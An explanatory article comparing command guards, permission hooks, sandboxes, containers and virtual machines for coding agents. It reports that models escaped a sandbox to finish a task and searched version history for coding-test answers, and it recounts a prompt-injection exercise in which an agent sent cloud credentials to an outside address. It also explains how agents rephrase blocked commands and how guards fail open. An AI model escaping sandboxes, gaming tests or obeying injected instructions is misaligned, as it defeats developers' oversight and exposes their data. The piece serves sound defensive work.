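# Command guards, containers and virtual machines for coding agents: what each protects, what it costs and when it is enough

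## What happens when a coding agent runs a command, and where can it be stopped?

A coding agent is a program that lets a large language model read and edit source files and run commands, such as builds and tests, on the developer's computer. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Running commands makes these agents useful but also risky, because a command that deletes old build files may differ by a few characters from one that deletes a month of work.

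Developers protect themselves from an agent's commands in two main ways. Some checks read a command before it starts and block it if it looks dangerous. Other protections let the command start but restrict the files and network addresses it can reach. What each can stop depends on when it acts, so it helps to follow one command from beginning to end.

### From a request to a deleted file

Suppose a developer opens an agent in a project directory (the workspace, which the agent is meant to edit) and types "clean up the build files". The agent program, which Anthropic's glossary calls the harness to distinguish it from the model inside it, sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools the model may use. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows one entry from such a list, a tool named "shell" with fields for a command, a working directory and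 a time limit.

The model cannot run commands itself. It only produces text, and when it needs to run a command, it writes a tool call in a fixed form that the agent program recognises. Anthropic's *Bash tool* explains that the model chooses the command and the application is responsible for everything else, including the safety checks. For the build files, the tool call might contain `rm -rf build`, which deletes the directory named "build" and everything in it without asking for confirmation. At this point the command is still a string in the agent program's memory, and no file has changed.

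The agent program then passes the string to a shell, which turns typed commands into running programs. The shell expands wildcards and variables first, so what runs can differ from the string the model wrote. In Claude Code, the aliases and functions from the developer's own shell startup file also apply to the agent's commands, according to Anthropic's tools reference.

A running program is a process, and a process that another process starts is its child. Here the developer starts the agent program from a terminal, the agent starts the shell, and the shell starts `rm` as a child process. Only the kernel, the core of the operating system, has direct access to the disk. It controls the disk, memory and network on behalf of all other programs, including `rm`. A process makes a request to the kernel through a system call, and shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) counts roughly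 340 kinds of system call on Linux.

The system call that deletes a file is `unlink`. Linux man-pages' *unlink(2)* lists the reasons the kernel may refuse the call. For instance, the process's user may lack write access to the directory that holds the file, the file may be immutable, or the filesystem may be read-only. None of the listed reasons concerns the purpose of the deletion. If none applies, the kernel removes the file's name without moving the file to a trash folder. Once no other name refers to the file and no process has it open, the kernel makes its space available for reuse.

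The agent program adds the command's output to the conversation and queries the model again. This loop continues until the model replies with a message for the developer instead of another tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, so a one-sentence prompt can lead to many commands that the developer did not foresee.

### Why the command has all of the user's access

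Operating systems decide access by user account, the identity under which a person's programs run and own files. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user and group numbers, and the kernel uses such numbers to decide what the process may access. Ordinarily, these numbers stay the same from terminal to agent to shell to `rm`, so the kernel treats a deletion proposed by a model the same as one typed by the developer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* tells users that Claude can do anything they can do from the command line.

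The command run for the harmless request about build files therefore has access to the developer's other projects, the SSH keys that open remote servers, and the files where cloud tools keep credentials. It also inherits the shell's environment variables, according to GNU's Bash manual. Developers often keep passwords and API keys in those variables. User accounts protect the operating system's files, which belong to an administrator account, but they leave the developer's work exposed, and that is harder to replace than an operating system that can be reinstalled in an afternoon.

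An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage or leak with the access it has. By default, that means everything the account can reach, including any remote system its credentials open. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that safeguards and model training have steadily made failures less likely, while the blast radius only grows as people give agents more access. If that is right, better models do not remove the need for the controls described below.

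### Control before the command starts

A command can first be stopped after the tool call but before it reaches the shell, while it is still text. The simplest control is a permission prompt, in which the agent program shows the command and waits for a person to approve it. A permission rule is a setting that determines in advance whether to allow, deny or require a prompt for every tool call that matches a pattern. For example, a developer might allow `npm test` and require a prompt for `git push`.

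A command guard is a program that reads the command and allows it, blocks it or asks a person, using whatever logic its maker has written. It commonly runs at a hook, a point where the agent program calls the user's own program, for instance just before using a tool. According to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on Claude Code, hooks run first, then deny rules, then ask rules, which normally send a matching call straight to a person or to a program standing in for one. The remaining calls go through the permission mode, a session-wide setting for how much the agent may do without asking, and then the allow rules. A call that is still undecided normally goes to the same person or program. A hook can block a call by itself, but its approval does not override a deny rule.

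The agent program, not the model, enforces all this. According to Anthropic's page on permissions, instructions to the model affect what it tries to do but not what the program allows. An instruction in the project notes never to delete source files may well work most of the time, but a deny rule applies even if the model ignores that instruction.

Permission prompts rely on the user's attention. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of them and paid less attention to each one as they saw more, an effect known as approval fatigue. Recent versions of Claude Code therefore start in a mode where a classifier, a model that sorts actions into acceptable and risky, reviews most actions in the user's place. Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and lets through about 17% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked for. That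 miss rate is tolerable when the classifier is one of several layers of protection, but too high when it is the only protection for files without a backup.

### Control while it runs, and around a separate system

Once the shell has started a command, its system calls matter and its wording doesn't. An operating-system sandbox works at this stage by having the kernel of the host (the developer's own machine and operating system) enforce extra limits on a process and its children. As Anthropic describes it, Claude Code's sandbox permits reading, permits writing inside the workspace, and denies network access by default. Under those limits, `rm -rf build` succeeds, but an attempt to delete files elsewhere in the home directory fails at the system call, however the command was phrased. Commands ordinarily inherit too much access, but in a sandbox every child process also inherits the restrictions.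 Codex applies a sandbox automatically in its default mode, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* notes that tools such as `git` and package managers inherit its boundaries when the agent starts them.

A container is a group of processes that have their own view of files, processes and the network but share a kernel with the processes running beside them. The developer's home directory is absent inside a container unless someone connects it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, separated from the host by a hypervisor, the software that divides the real hardware. System calls made inside the virtual machine go to its own kernel, so a process that exploited a flaw in that kernel would control the virtual machine but would still have to get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

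Neither arrangement is much use for coding until the developer gives the agent the project to work on, usually by mounting the workspace, which makes a host directory visible inside. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that code in a writable mounted directory can still be modified, and that data the agent can read can leak through any permitted network access.

Protection also depends on which processes the sandbox encloses, and turning it on may not confine everything the agent runs. Bolin says that Codex's sandbox covers the agent's built-in shell tool but leaves third-party tools to enforce their own limits. Claude Code's built-in sandbox has a similar scope. Anthropic says that hooks and the helper programs that supply extra tools run directly on the host unless the developer puts the entire agent inside a boundary.

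### Judging text and limiting effects

Controls that act before a command starts check its text, and the rest limit its effects. For example, an agent cleaning up a project may well propose `make clean`, a step many projects define, which runs whatever deletions the build file lists. The command contains no path and no mention of deleting, so a guard that reads only the command must decide without that information, whereas a sandbox applies its limits to each deletion as it happens. Anthropic acknowledges the same gap in its file rules, which do not cover a script that opens files itself, and refers readers to the sandbox for enforcement. In *Bash tool*, Anthropic calls the sample text check it offers developers a tripwire for obvious mistakes and names isolation as the real control.

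Text checks can catch some harmful commands that limits on effects miss. Inside the workspace, a sandbox doesn't distinguish uncommitted source code from the contents of `build`, and will let the agent delete either. Network limits have the same problem, because a request that reads a company database and one that erases it may go to the same permitted address. A guard that recognises a command for discarding uncommitted changes can at least stop and ask for approval. OpenAI's *Local shell* tells developers to sandbox execution or add strict lists of allowed and denied commands, but the two fail on different commands, so neither can replace the other.

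Products combine sandboxes with approval. When a command needs to go beyond Codex's sandbox, Codex asks for approval. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether to enforce it. Anthropic acknowledges that a tired user's click or a persuasive malicious instruction can lead to a command running without the sandbox. When an agent asks to run a command outside such a sandbox, the protection is about as strong as the approval process.

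### Three sources of harm

Anthropic sorts the risks by whether users, the model or outside attackers cause them. Sorting them by how hard the source of harm tries to get past a check is more useful for comparing protections, and gives slightly different groups.

The mildest source of harmful commands is an honest mistake. The agent has the wrong path or wrongly assumes a directory is disposable, or the developer asked for the wrong thing. Nothing pushes the command towards an unusual form, so it tends to take a form the guard's author expected, and text checks have their best chance of catching it.

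An agent that works around a restriction to finish its task is harder to stop. A refusal need not end the loop described above. If a person denies a command in Claude Code and gives a reason, the program passes the reason to the model, which continues and may propose a different command with the same effect. This can happen without any malicious intent. Anthropic reports that its models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task and have searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. It adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. A guard that recognises one form of a command gives poor protection against repeated attempts in other forms. A boundary that limits a command's effects does not depend on its form, though the sandbox escape shows that boundaries can also fail.

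The third source is an attacker, who has two ways in. One is prompt injection, text that reaches the agent, perhaps in a web page or a project's README file, and steers it towards the attacker's aim. On a benchmark of such attacks, Anthropic puts the success rate against its Claude Opus 4.7 at about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5–6% after a hundred adaptive ones. The rate can be far higher when the text comes through the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, it asked the agent to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the attack, through file boundaries that keep the credentials out of reach and egress control, which limits the network destinations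 a process can reach.

The attacker's other way in is malicious code, such as a software package whose installer or tests do something harmful. This attack can work without any error by the model. The model proposes `npm test`, which the developer has allowed, and the damage happens in a child process whose code never appeared in any tool call.

The strength of the boundary needed also depends on the source of harm. shayon.dev argues that on a developer's laptop the worry is an agent that is mostly helpful but sometimes careless, reading keys or writing outside the project, and that kernel attacks are outside that threat model. This seems right for honest mistakes, and an operating-system sandbox is a proportionate answer to them. But code written by an attacker may target the kernel itself, and a virtual machine's separate kernel then starts to justify its overhead.

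## How does a command guard decide what to block?

A command guard decides whether to block a command by checking its text, so its decisions depend first on what text it receives. The check can be in the agent program's settings, in a separate program that a hook starts, or in the shell, and it receives different information in each place.

### Where the check can sit

Permission rules come with the agent program. In Claude Code, a rule names a tool and gives a pattern for its arguments, so `Bash(git *)` covers the Git commands that the agent sends to Bash, its shell tool. A simple pattern can block too much, because commands that begin alike can do very different things. *cc safety net*, the README of a command guard that competes with such rules, gives the example of a rule against every command beginning with `git checkout`. The rule stops `git checkout -- file`, which overwrites a file's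 uncommitted changes, but it also stops `git checkout -b`, which only creates a branch. Rules can also miss commands they should block, because a pattern written for a command's options in one order does not match them in another.

A hook runs a program, chosen by the developer, that decides whether to block a tool call. The program receives the whole call, including the agent's working directory, so it can examine the project as well as the command. It can also cover other tools, such as the one that edits files. But it receives the command as the model wrote it, before the shell expands variables and wildcards. Crosley points out in *Claude Code Hooks Explained* that a hook's refusal holds even in the mode that skips permission prompts. Each agent program has its own hook format, so a guard that supports several needs an adapter for each. Apache Magpie's *agent-guard* therefore keeps its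 rules in one core, with a thin adapter for each agent.

A shell-level wrapper replaces the dangerous command. A developer can define a shell function or alias named `rm`, or put a program with that name early in the search path, the list of directories where the shell looks for programs. The wrapper inspects its arguments and then either runs the real `rm` or refuses. The shell has already expanded any wildcards, so the wrapper receives the actual file names. A wrapper program on the search path can also catch `rm` calls that a build script makes during `make clean`, which a hook never receives. An alias or function normally works only in the shell that defines it, and every kind of wrapper covers only the programs it replaces.

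The small project *github-guard* provides `gg`, a wrapper around Git and GitHub's command-line tool. It allows `gg status` but blocks `gg push --force origin main`, which would overwrite shared history. *oops-guard* (2026), another small project, wraps the shell. Before a dangerous command runs, it works out how many files the command would delete, which database it would affect and whether there is uncommitted work, then asks a person whether to proceed. A person with approval fatigue is more likely to pause at the number of files they would lose than at another shell command.

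### What passes between the agent and a hook

Before Claude Code runs a shell command, it starts the hook program and sends it a description of the tool call in JSON, a text format made of named fields. In the format that Anthropic's *Hooks reference* sets out, a call that would discard uncommitted work looks like this, with some fields left out:

```json
{
  "tool_name": "Bash",
  "tool_input": { "command": "git reset --hard HEAD" },
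  "cwd": "/home/ana/shop"
}
```

To refuse, the hook program prints a reply:

```json
{
  "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "This discards uncommitted changes. Stash them first."
  }
}
```

Claude Code then blocks the command and gives the model the reason. If the hook prints nothing and exits normally, Claude Code does not treat that as approval and still checks the call against the permission rules.

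A simpler guard can skip the JSON reply and signal its decision through its exit code, the number every program returns when it ends. In Claude Code, exit code 2 blocks the command, and the model receives whatever the program wrote to its error stream. Any other non-zero code normally counts as a fault in the hook, and the command goes ahead. This includes 1, the usual failure code on Unix systems, and Anthropic warns people who write policy hooks about it. By default, therefore, a guard that crashes, times out or has a mistyped location in the settings blocks nothing. Recent versions of Claude Code have a setting, `onFailure: "block"`, that makes a hook block the command in all these cases. Anyone who relies on a guard should probably turn this setting on.

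According to GitHub, its Copilot agents deny a tool call if a hook program that runs before it exits with any non-zero code, so a crash in the hook blocks the call. A timeout always lets the call through, even if an administrator installed the hook as company policy. A script that ends with code 1 blocks the command in Copilot but lets it run in Claude Code, which is a good reason to test a guard after moving it between agents.

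The sample guard in Anthropic's reference is a few lines long and denies any command that contains `rm -rf`. The settings run it only for commands that match `rm *`, so the script doesn't start needlessly. It works as a demonstration, but a guard for daily use has to make finer distinctions, because in Anthropic's walkthrough the sample blocks `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which deletes temporary files.

### From command to verdict in dcg

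Destructive Command Guard (dcg) is an open-source hook program for Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and several other agents. Version 0.5.6 follows a fixed series of steps to decide whether to block a command (Emanuel and Gordon, 2026, *destructive_command_guard*).

dcg first parses the JSON and extracts the command. It immediately allows any tool call that isn't for the shell, such as a file edit.

The guard then normalises the command by removing the directory from the program's name, so `/usr/bin/git` becomes `git` and one pattern matches both. It doesn't change paths in the arguments.

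Next, dcg does a quick search for keywords. It groups its patterns into more than 50 packs, and each pack lists the keywords that make it relevant to a command. If a command contains no keyword from any enabled pack, dcg allows it without further checks. Emanuel and Gordon say that more than 99% of harmless commands are allowed at this point. The packs for Git and file deletion are on by default, but developers have to enable most of the others, including those for Amazon's cloud and for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. Without the Kubernetes pack, dcg allows a command that deletes a whole Kubernetes namespace.

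If a command does contain a keyword, dcg compares it with a list of regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. It tries 34 safe patterns first and allows the command immediately if one matches. Otherwise, it tries 16 destructive patterns and blocks the command with an explanation if one matches. If no pattern matches, the command runs.

The README traces `git reset --hard HEAD` through these steps. The command returns every tracked file to its state at the last commit, the latest snapshot that Git has saved, and discards any later changes. Times are in microseconds, or millionths of a second, from the start of the evaluation:

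| Time | Step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Keyword search | Finds "git", so checking continues |
| 2.1 | Normalising | Changes nothing |
| 5.3 | Safe patterns | No match among 34 |
| 12.7 | Destructive patterns | Matches the pattern for a hard reset |
| 12.9 | Verdict | Block |

In the trace, the keyword search comes before normalising. The README gives the opposite order, but the order makes no difference to this command. The 13 microseconds cover only the decision. The agent program also has to start dcg as a new process for each command, which probably takes longer.

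Checking safe patterns first lets dcg distinguish between commands that begin the same way. `git checkout -b feature` matches a safe pattern for creating branches, so dcg allows it without checking the destructive list. `git checkout -- file.txt`, which discards changes to a file, matches no safe pattern, so dcg checks it against the destructive list and blocks it. A broad permission rule for `git checkout` would treat both commands the same way.

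A command can also contain dangerous text that nothing will execute, such as a search for the words "rm -rf". dcg therefore classifies each part of a command by its role. It checks the parts that the shell will execute, skips comments, and treats quoted text as data when it follows a program such as `grep`, which only searches files. So dcg allows `grep "rm -rf" notes.md` but blocks `rm -rf /`. It treats the same quoted words as code after `bash -c`, because that option tells Bash to execute them. If dcg cannot tell the role of some text, it treats the text as executable.

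These rules still block some ordinary work. dcg blocks `rm -rf` everywhere outside temporary directories because a typo or a wrongly expanded variable can make it delete critical files. If an agent asked to clean up the build files tried to run `rm -rf build`, dcg would block it. The developer can add that exact command to an allowlist for one project or for all of them.

### Scripts inside a command

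Agents often write short programs inside a command, for instance with `python -c`, which runs the code that follows it. They also use heredocs, blocks of text written into a command for a program to read as input. Patterns for shell commands work badly on Python, so dcg inspects embedded code in three tiers, each slower than the one before.

The first tier uses regular expressions to look for signs of embedded code, with a target of under 100 microseconds. Commands without such signs skip the other tiers. The second tier extracts the embedded text, usually in under a millisecond, and stops at one megabyte, 10,000 lines, ten heredocs or 50 milliseconds. The third tier, with a target of five milliseconds, parses the extracted text into a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure. It then checks the tree for dangerous structures, such as a Python call that starts another program with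 `rm -rf` among its arguments.

If the embedded code is itself a shell script, dcg extracts each command and sends it through the whole pipeline again. If it refuses any of them, it blocks the outer command. Heredocs can also hold plain text, and dcg lets an agent write a safety guide to a file even though the guide mentions `git reset --hard`. dcg checks only code that the agent writes into the command and does not open a script file that the command names.

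### Deadlines and "zero false negatives"

dcg normally lets a command run if analysis fails or takes too long. Analysis of each command has a hard limit of 200 milliseconds, after which dcg allows the command and logs a warning. Individual steps have shorter limits. Pattern matching has a target of 100 microseconds, and if it takes more than a millisecond, dcg stops and allows the command.

Regular expressions are one reason for the limits. About 85% of dcg's patterns run on an engine whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the command. The rest need a feature called lookahead, for instance to match `--force` but not `--force-with-lease`, and run on an engine that can take exponentially long in the worst case. A busy machine can also cause delays. On a laptop running a large build, a program may wait more than a millisecond for its turn on the processor.

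dcg also warns and allows the command if it cannot parse an embedded script or runs out of time extracting it. When it has to skip the full analysis, it still runs a quick search for a few of the worst operations, such as Python's function for deleting a directory tree. Developers can change two settings so that these failures block the command instead.

Emanuel and Gordon give their reason: "A blocked legitimate command is more disruptive than a missed dangerous one." But the same README also ranks these two errors in the opposite order. It lists "zero false negatives" (the guard never allows a destructive command) among its design principles and explains that a few extra confirmations are acceptable but lost work is not.

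The program follows the first of them. By design, dcg allows any command that matches no pattern, so every destructive command without a pattern is a false negative, and each fail-open rule can add more. "Zero false negatives" makes sense only as a description of how broadly the authors write patterns for the operations they cover, such as recursive deletion. The README gives no measured miss rate.

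Allowing unknown commands by default is still the right choice, because a guard that blocked everything it did not recognise would interrupt most builds and tests, and developers would soon uninstall it. Emanuel and Gordon also state that they assume a well-intentioned but fallible agent, and honest mistakes are the easiest for a text check to catch. CC Safety Net's *Security Policy* describes more accurately what any command guard can guarantee. It classes a missed destructive command as an ordinary bug to be reported publicly, and reserves private reports for cases where the guard itself does harm, such as leaking a secret into its log.

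### Matching text and analysing commands

CC Safety Net relies more heavily on parsing. *cc-safety-net* (kenryu, 2026) describes version 2.7.10, released in November, as a hook that works out what a command does even when its options are reordered or it is wrapped in another command.

A parser splits a command into the program, its options and the things it acts on. `-rf`, `-r -f` and `--recursive --force` then become the same two options, so one rule covers them all. A list of regular expressions has to allow for each spelling. For example, dcg's safe patterns for temporary directories have to handle combined, separate and long options, and variables with and without quotation marks. `git restore` is even harder to match because its effect depends on which options are combined. With `--staged`, it harmlessly removes a file from the next commit, but with `--worktree` added, it also discards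 changes. dcg handles both cases correctly, but only because its developers foresaw the combination.

CC Safety Net also checks the command's target. It blocks `rm -rf` on dangerous targets, but its default preset, Standard, permits the command inside the project. An agent could therefore delete `build` without the developer adding an exception, but it could also delete a source directory.

A guard cannot judge every command by parsing it, since some commands determine their target only while they run. The presets that kenryu documents let the developer choose how the guard handles such commands. Standard blocks destructive commands that the analyser can recognise. Strict also blocks commands that it cannot parse or verify, which occasionally causes false alarms on advanced shell code. Paranoid also blocks `rm -rf` inside the project and one-line scripts for interpreters such as Python. The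 preset therefore determines whether the guard fails open or closed, and a developer is more likely to notice that choice there than in a timeout setting.

The other large difference is that CC Safety Net protects secrets by blocking access to SSH keys, `.env` files (where projects often keep passwords), Amazon cloud credentials and the login details of coding agents. The rules cover shell commands and the agent's own tools for reading, editing and searching files. Under Standard, an agent may check whether a sensitive file exists but not read it. dcg has no equivalent. It lets file tools run, and its default packs target destructive commands, which do not include reading a key. kenryu says that the hook is not a sandbox and does not watch network traffic, so it can refuse a recognisable attempt to read a key but cannot stop the key from being sent elsewhere once it has been read.

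GitHub's *Tool Guardian Hook*, a Bash script of about 200 lines for Copilot, is one of the simpler command guards. It searches the text of each tool call for about 20 patterns in six categories: file deletion, Git, databases, file permissions, network transfers, and a combined category for administrator commands and package publishing. Any match blocks the call, unless the developer has chosen a mode that only logs it. According to its README, the script does not analyse what a command means and may produce false positives.

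The source code shows why the script blocks harmless tool calls. It matches text regardless of case or of whether the text is a command to be run, so searching a file for the words "git reset --hard" triggers the same refusal as running the command. The pattern for `TRUNCATE`, a database command that empties a table, matches the word "truncate" anywhere in a tool call. The pattern for `rm -rf /`, which deletes the root directory, also matches `rm -rf /tmp/cache`.

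The published rules of the three guards lead to these decisions with default settings:

| Action | dcg | CC Safety Net | Tool Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git reset --hard HEAD` | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| `git checkout -b feature` | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| `rm -rf ./build` in the workspace | Blocks | Allows | Blocks |
| `rm -rf /tmp/cache` | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| Reading a private SSH key | Allows | Blocks | Allows |

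The Tool Guardian column is accurate only if the script receives the command, and it may no longer do so. The spring 2026 copy of the script reads the tool's arguments from a field named `toolInput`, but in GitHub's current documentation that field is named `toolArgs` for hooks configured this way. If the script cannot find its field, it stops with an error, which Copilot treats as a refusal. The guard would therefore probably block every tool call until someone corrects the name. This failure is easy to notice, and the script, unlike a full shell parser, is short enough to read and repair in a few minutes.

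### What a refusal does for the agent

When a guard refuses a command, the refusal goes back to the model, just as a person's refusal does. Anthropic describes this feedback as a way for Claude to adjust its approach. If the message only reports that the command was blocked, the model has to infer what was wrong. A good message includes the danger and a safer way to reach the same goal.

For `git reset --hard`, dcg explains that the command destroys uncommitted changes and suggests `git stash`, which sets those changes aside so the developer can restore them. Stashing also returns tracked files to their state at the last commit, which is often all the agent needed from the reset. For `git clean`, which deletes files that Git does not track, dcg suggests a dry run with `git clean -n` to list the files it would delete. It suggests `--force-with-lease` in place of a forced push because this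 option refuses to overwrite commits on the server that the developer has not yet seen.

A guard's suggestions help only if its own rules permit them. Tool Guardian recommends `--force-with-lease` when an agent tries to force-push to the main branch, but its pattern for forced pushes also matches that option, so an agent that took the advice and pushed to the same branch would be blocked again. Tool Guardian also recommends `npm publish --dry-run`, which it blocks too. dcg avoids the force-push problem with the lookahead pattern described above, but it gives worse advice when it blocks a command that deletes a database table. It suggests considering `TRUNCATE`, which empties the table and which dcg's PostgreSQL pack also blocks.

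The message also has to reach the model. dcg sends Claude Code a JSON reply, but it sends Codex the reason through the error stream with exit code 2, because Codex rejects replies that contain unrecognized fields. Tool Guardian prints its suggestions as ordinary text and exits with code 1. GitHub says Copilot reports this exit code as an error in the hook, so the model probably never receives the suggestions. A JSON refusal with a reason would reach the model. GitHub's *Using hooks with Copilot CLI for predictable, policy-compliant execution* lists clear messages about policy among the purposes of such hooks.

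A guard sometimes blocks a command that the agent should run. When `git pull --rebase`, which replays local commits on top of newer ones from the server, fails partway, the usual repair is to discard the half-finished changes. dcg normally blocks the commands that do this, and Emanuel and Gordon report that agents routinely got stuck and had to ask a person to type them. dcg now relaxes four of its rules while Git's files show a rebase in progress. If there is anything left to clean up after the rebase, dcg offers a permit that covers one discard and expires after two minutes by default.

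dcg can also issue a short code that allows one blocked command, in the same directory, for up to 24 hours. An agent that reads the code in a refusal message could use it as easily as a person could. In Codex, dcg omits these codes and the allowlist commands from the message the model receives, so a person is more likely to decide on the exception.

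## What does a command guard miss?

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. This check must always run, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson explains in the second volume that "small enough" means small enough to prove correct.

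Anderson argues that programs allowed to skip the check become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two conditions themselves. A guard that allows `make clean` without reading the build file therefore relies on the build file, which the agent can edit.

No command guard discussed here meets this standard, and their makers don't claim that any does. Anderson's conditions are still useful for finding where a guard will fail.

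### Effects that the command text does not show

dcg does not open the scripts that a command starts, and Emanuel and Gordon list this among its inherent limitations.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much harm this can let through. They built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request leads the agent to run a project tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without an approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. With CARE, a checker that applies rules and sends unclear cases to a language model, 69.6% did.

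A stricter check had a language model judge each command using the whole conversation. Harm fell to 17.6%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the safe versions. The dangerous and safe versions look identical to a checker that receives only text, so it can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other.

Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs the command in a container without network access before judging it, and records which files the command changes and which connections it attempts. A language model reviews the record, and Caper then either keeps the changes or restores the container's earlier state. Harm fell to 7.8%, and Caper blocked 1.0% of safe twins. The median wait was about three seconds per decision. Caper cannot undo anything that happens outside the container, and the tests did not include an attacker who adapts to it.

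dcg has a partial remedy of its own, a separate scan that finds commands in shell scripts, build files and similar places and checks them against the same patterns. A team can run it before each commit, where it may catch a dangerous cleanup step that someone is about to add to the project. It does not run at the moment the agent starts a script.

### Actions outside the shell

An agent can destroy as much work by overwriting a source file with its editing tool as by deleting the file from the shell. dcg does not check file tools. CC Safety Net does, but kenryu describes those checks only as protection for secrets.

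Remote services are harder for a command guard to cover. Many agents connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a model extra tools. An agent may delete records from a hosted database through an MCP tool, with no shell command for the guard to read. In some agents a hook can intercept these calls, but the guard's author would need to know what each service's operations do. Emanuel and Gordon say that dcg does not intercept direct calls to such services.

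Some agent programs have no place to attach a guard. Aider, for instance, has no hook that runs before a shell command. dcg's installer can only make sure that Git's hooks run in Aider, and these run when someone commits, which is too late to stop a command from deleting a file.

### Commands without a rule

Even when a guard receives the command, it may time out or have no rule for it, for example if the command uses a destructive option of a newly released tool. In either case, dcg lets the command run. Enabling more rule packs lets dcg catch more commands, but the developer has to know in advance which tools the agent will use.

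Other losses come from commands that nobody would want to block. Emanuel and Gordon give the example of a `git commit` that includes the wrong files.

A guard can also miss a command that its rules forbid if its checker parses the command differently from the shell. *ParseGap* (2026) found that six of eight production agents allowed a command that their checker and the shell parsed differently.

Testing helps a guard's author find such errors but cannot show that none remain. dcg has more than 80 unit tests and a larger suite with hundreds of command scenarios, but these are good evidence only about the scenarios they cover. Anderson made the same point in 1972 about teams that tried to break into computers. If a team failed, it was still unknown whether the system was secure.

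### A missing or altered hook

A guard blocks nothing if it isn't running, and the developer may not notice. Emanuel and Gordon warn that Claude Code can remove dcg's hook without notice when it rewrites its settings file. They recommend a check at shell startup that prints a warning if the hook is missing. Copilot's command-line agent keeps its hooks in each repository, so installing dcg in one project does not protect others. When another agent, Hermes, runs without a terminal, as scheduled jobs often do, it silently drops hooks that the user has not approved in advance.

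In all these cases the agent keeps working normally. A session with no blocked commands could mean that the guard found nothing wrong or that it never ran, so it makes sense to test the hook after every installation and major update. CC Safety Net has a `doctor` command for this, and dcg's documentation includes a sample tool call that the guard should refuse.

Guards are also easy to tamper with. dcg runs with the same permissions as Claude Code, and the agent's commands run under the same user account that owns the settings that start dcg. dcg reads settings and exceptions from files inside the project, and project settings override the user's own. This is convenient for teams, but it puts part of the policy in the directory that the agent is meant to edit. Reviewers should check changes to those files as carefully as changes to the guard itself.

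Attackers can even use hooks to run their own commands. Anthropic describes a flaw in earlier versions of Claude Code, which read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder. If an attacker had committed a hook to the repository, it would run as soon as the user opened the project. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before it reads those settings.

### Fifteen ways to read one file

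*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) uses a research group's flow solver to show in detail how several controls can leave gaps between them. The solver's build needs files of unpublished or licensed physical models. Claude Code edits and builds the solver, so the compiler has to read those files, but their contents must not reach the language model because the conversation leaves the machine.

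Roy listed fifteen routes by which the contents could reach the agent and judged which of four controls covered each one:

| Control | Routes covered | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules | 3 | Command text and file paths |
| Operating-system sandbox | 9 | File paths |
| Container | 0 | User account and mounted directories |
| Instruction file | 0 | The full rule, without enforcing it |

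The permission rules and the sandbox covered the same two routes. The sandbox alone covered seven more, mostly reads in which no program name or path matched the rules. The rules alone covered one, the agent's built-in tool for reading files, which is outside the sandbox. Neither covered the remaining five, in which a program the agent is allowed to use, such as a build step or an MCP server, reads the file for it.

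These numbers apply to one configuration, and most come from reasoning rather than testing. Roy saw only two routes refused, both on decoy files, and did not try the other thirteen. No second person checked the classification. Each route also stands for a class of reads, so "nine of fifteen" does not mean that the sandbox would stop 60% of attempts. The container scored zero because the protected files were in the mounted project. Leaving them out would have protected them, but the program would no longer have compiled.

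Roy's more general finding seems sound. The controls could check a path, an account or the wording of a command, but not which program was reading the file, so a permission given to the compiler also applied to the agent that started it.

A long list of permission rules is hard to verify. Over five weeks, Roy's list of forbidden patterns grew from 14 rules to 586, though the number of protected locations stayed at two. The last revision added 30 rules, all for commands already on the list, because fifteen of them had rules for the protected directory but not for the protected file. Nobody had been trying to get past the rules. The list had become too long to check by reading, which Anderson's third condition is meant to prevent.

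### What unnecessary blocks cost

A longer list also interrupts more work. Roy counted 64 refusals in seven weeks of research. In 54 of them, the agent had joined several commands in one line and only one contained something forbidden, but Claude Code refused the whole line. In one common case, the agent tried to delete the build directory, configure the project and compile it, and the rule against deletion stopped all three steps. None of the refusals blocked ordinary work on the protected files. Roy did not count the commands that the rules allowed, so we can't calculate a rate of false alarms.

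After each refusal, the agent has to try again or the developer has to decide what to do. The harm is greater if developers respond by weakening the protection. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. These figures concern Claude Code's own prompts, but developers can disable a tiresome guard just as easily.

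### Can a model judge what patterns cannot?

One answer to these problems is to replace fixed patterns with a language model that can judge what a command means and whether the user wanted it. Claude Code's classifier-based auto mode does this, and Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the sequence of checks. Tools that only read or search run without review, as do calls that match a narrow allow rule. Auto mode ignores very broad allow rules, such as one for any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands through. It allows file edits inside the project because the developer can review them through version control. Everything else, including other shell commands, goes to a classifier.

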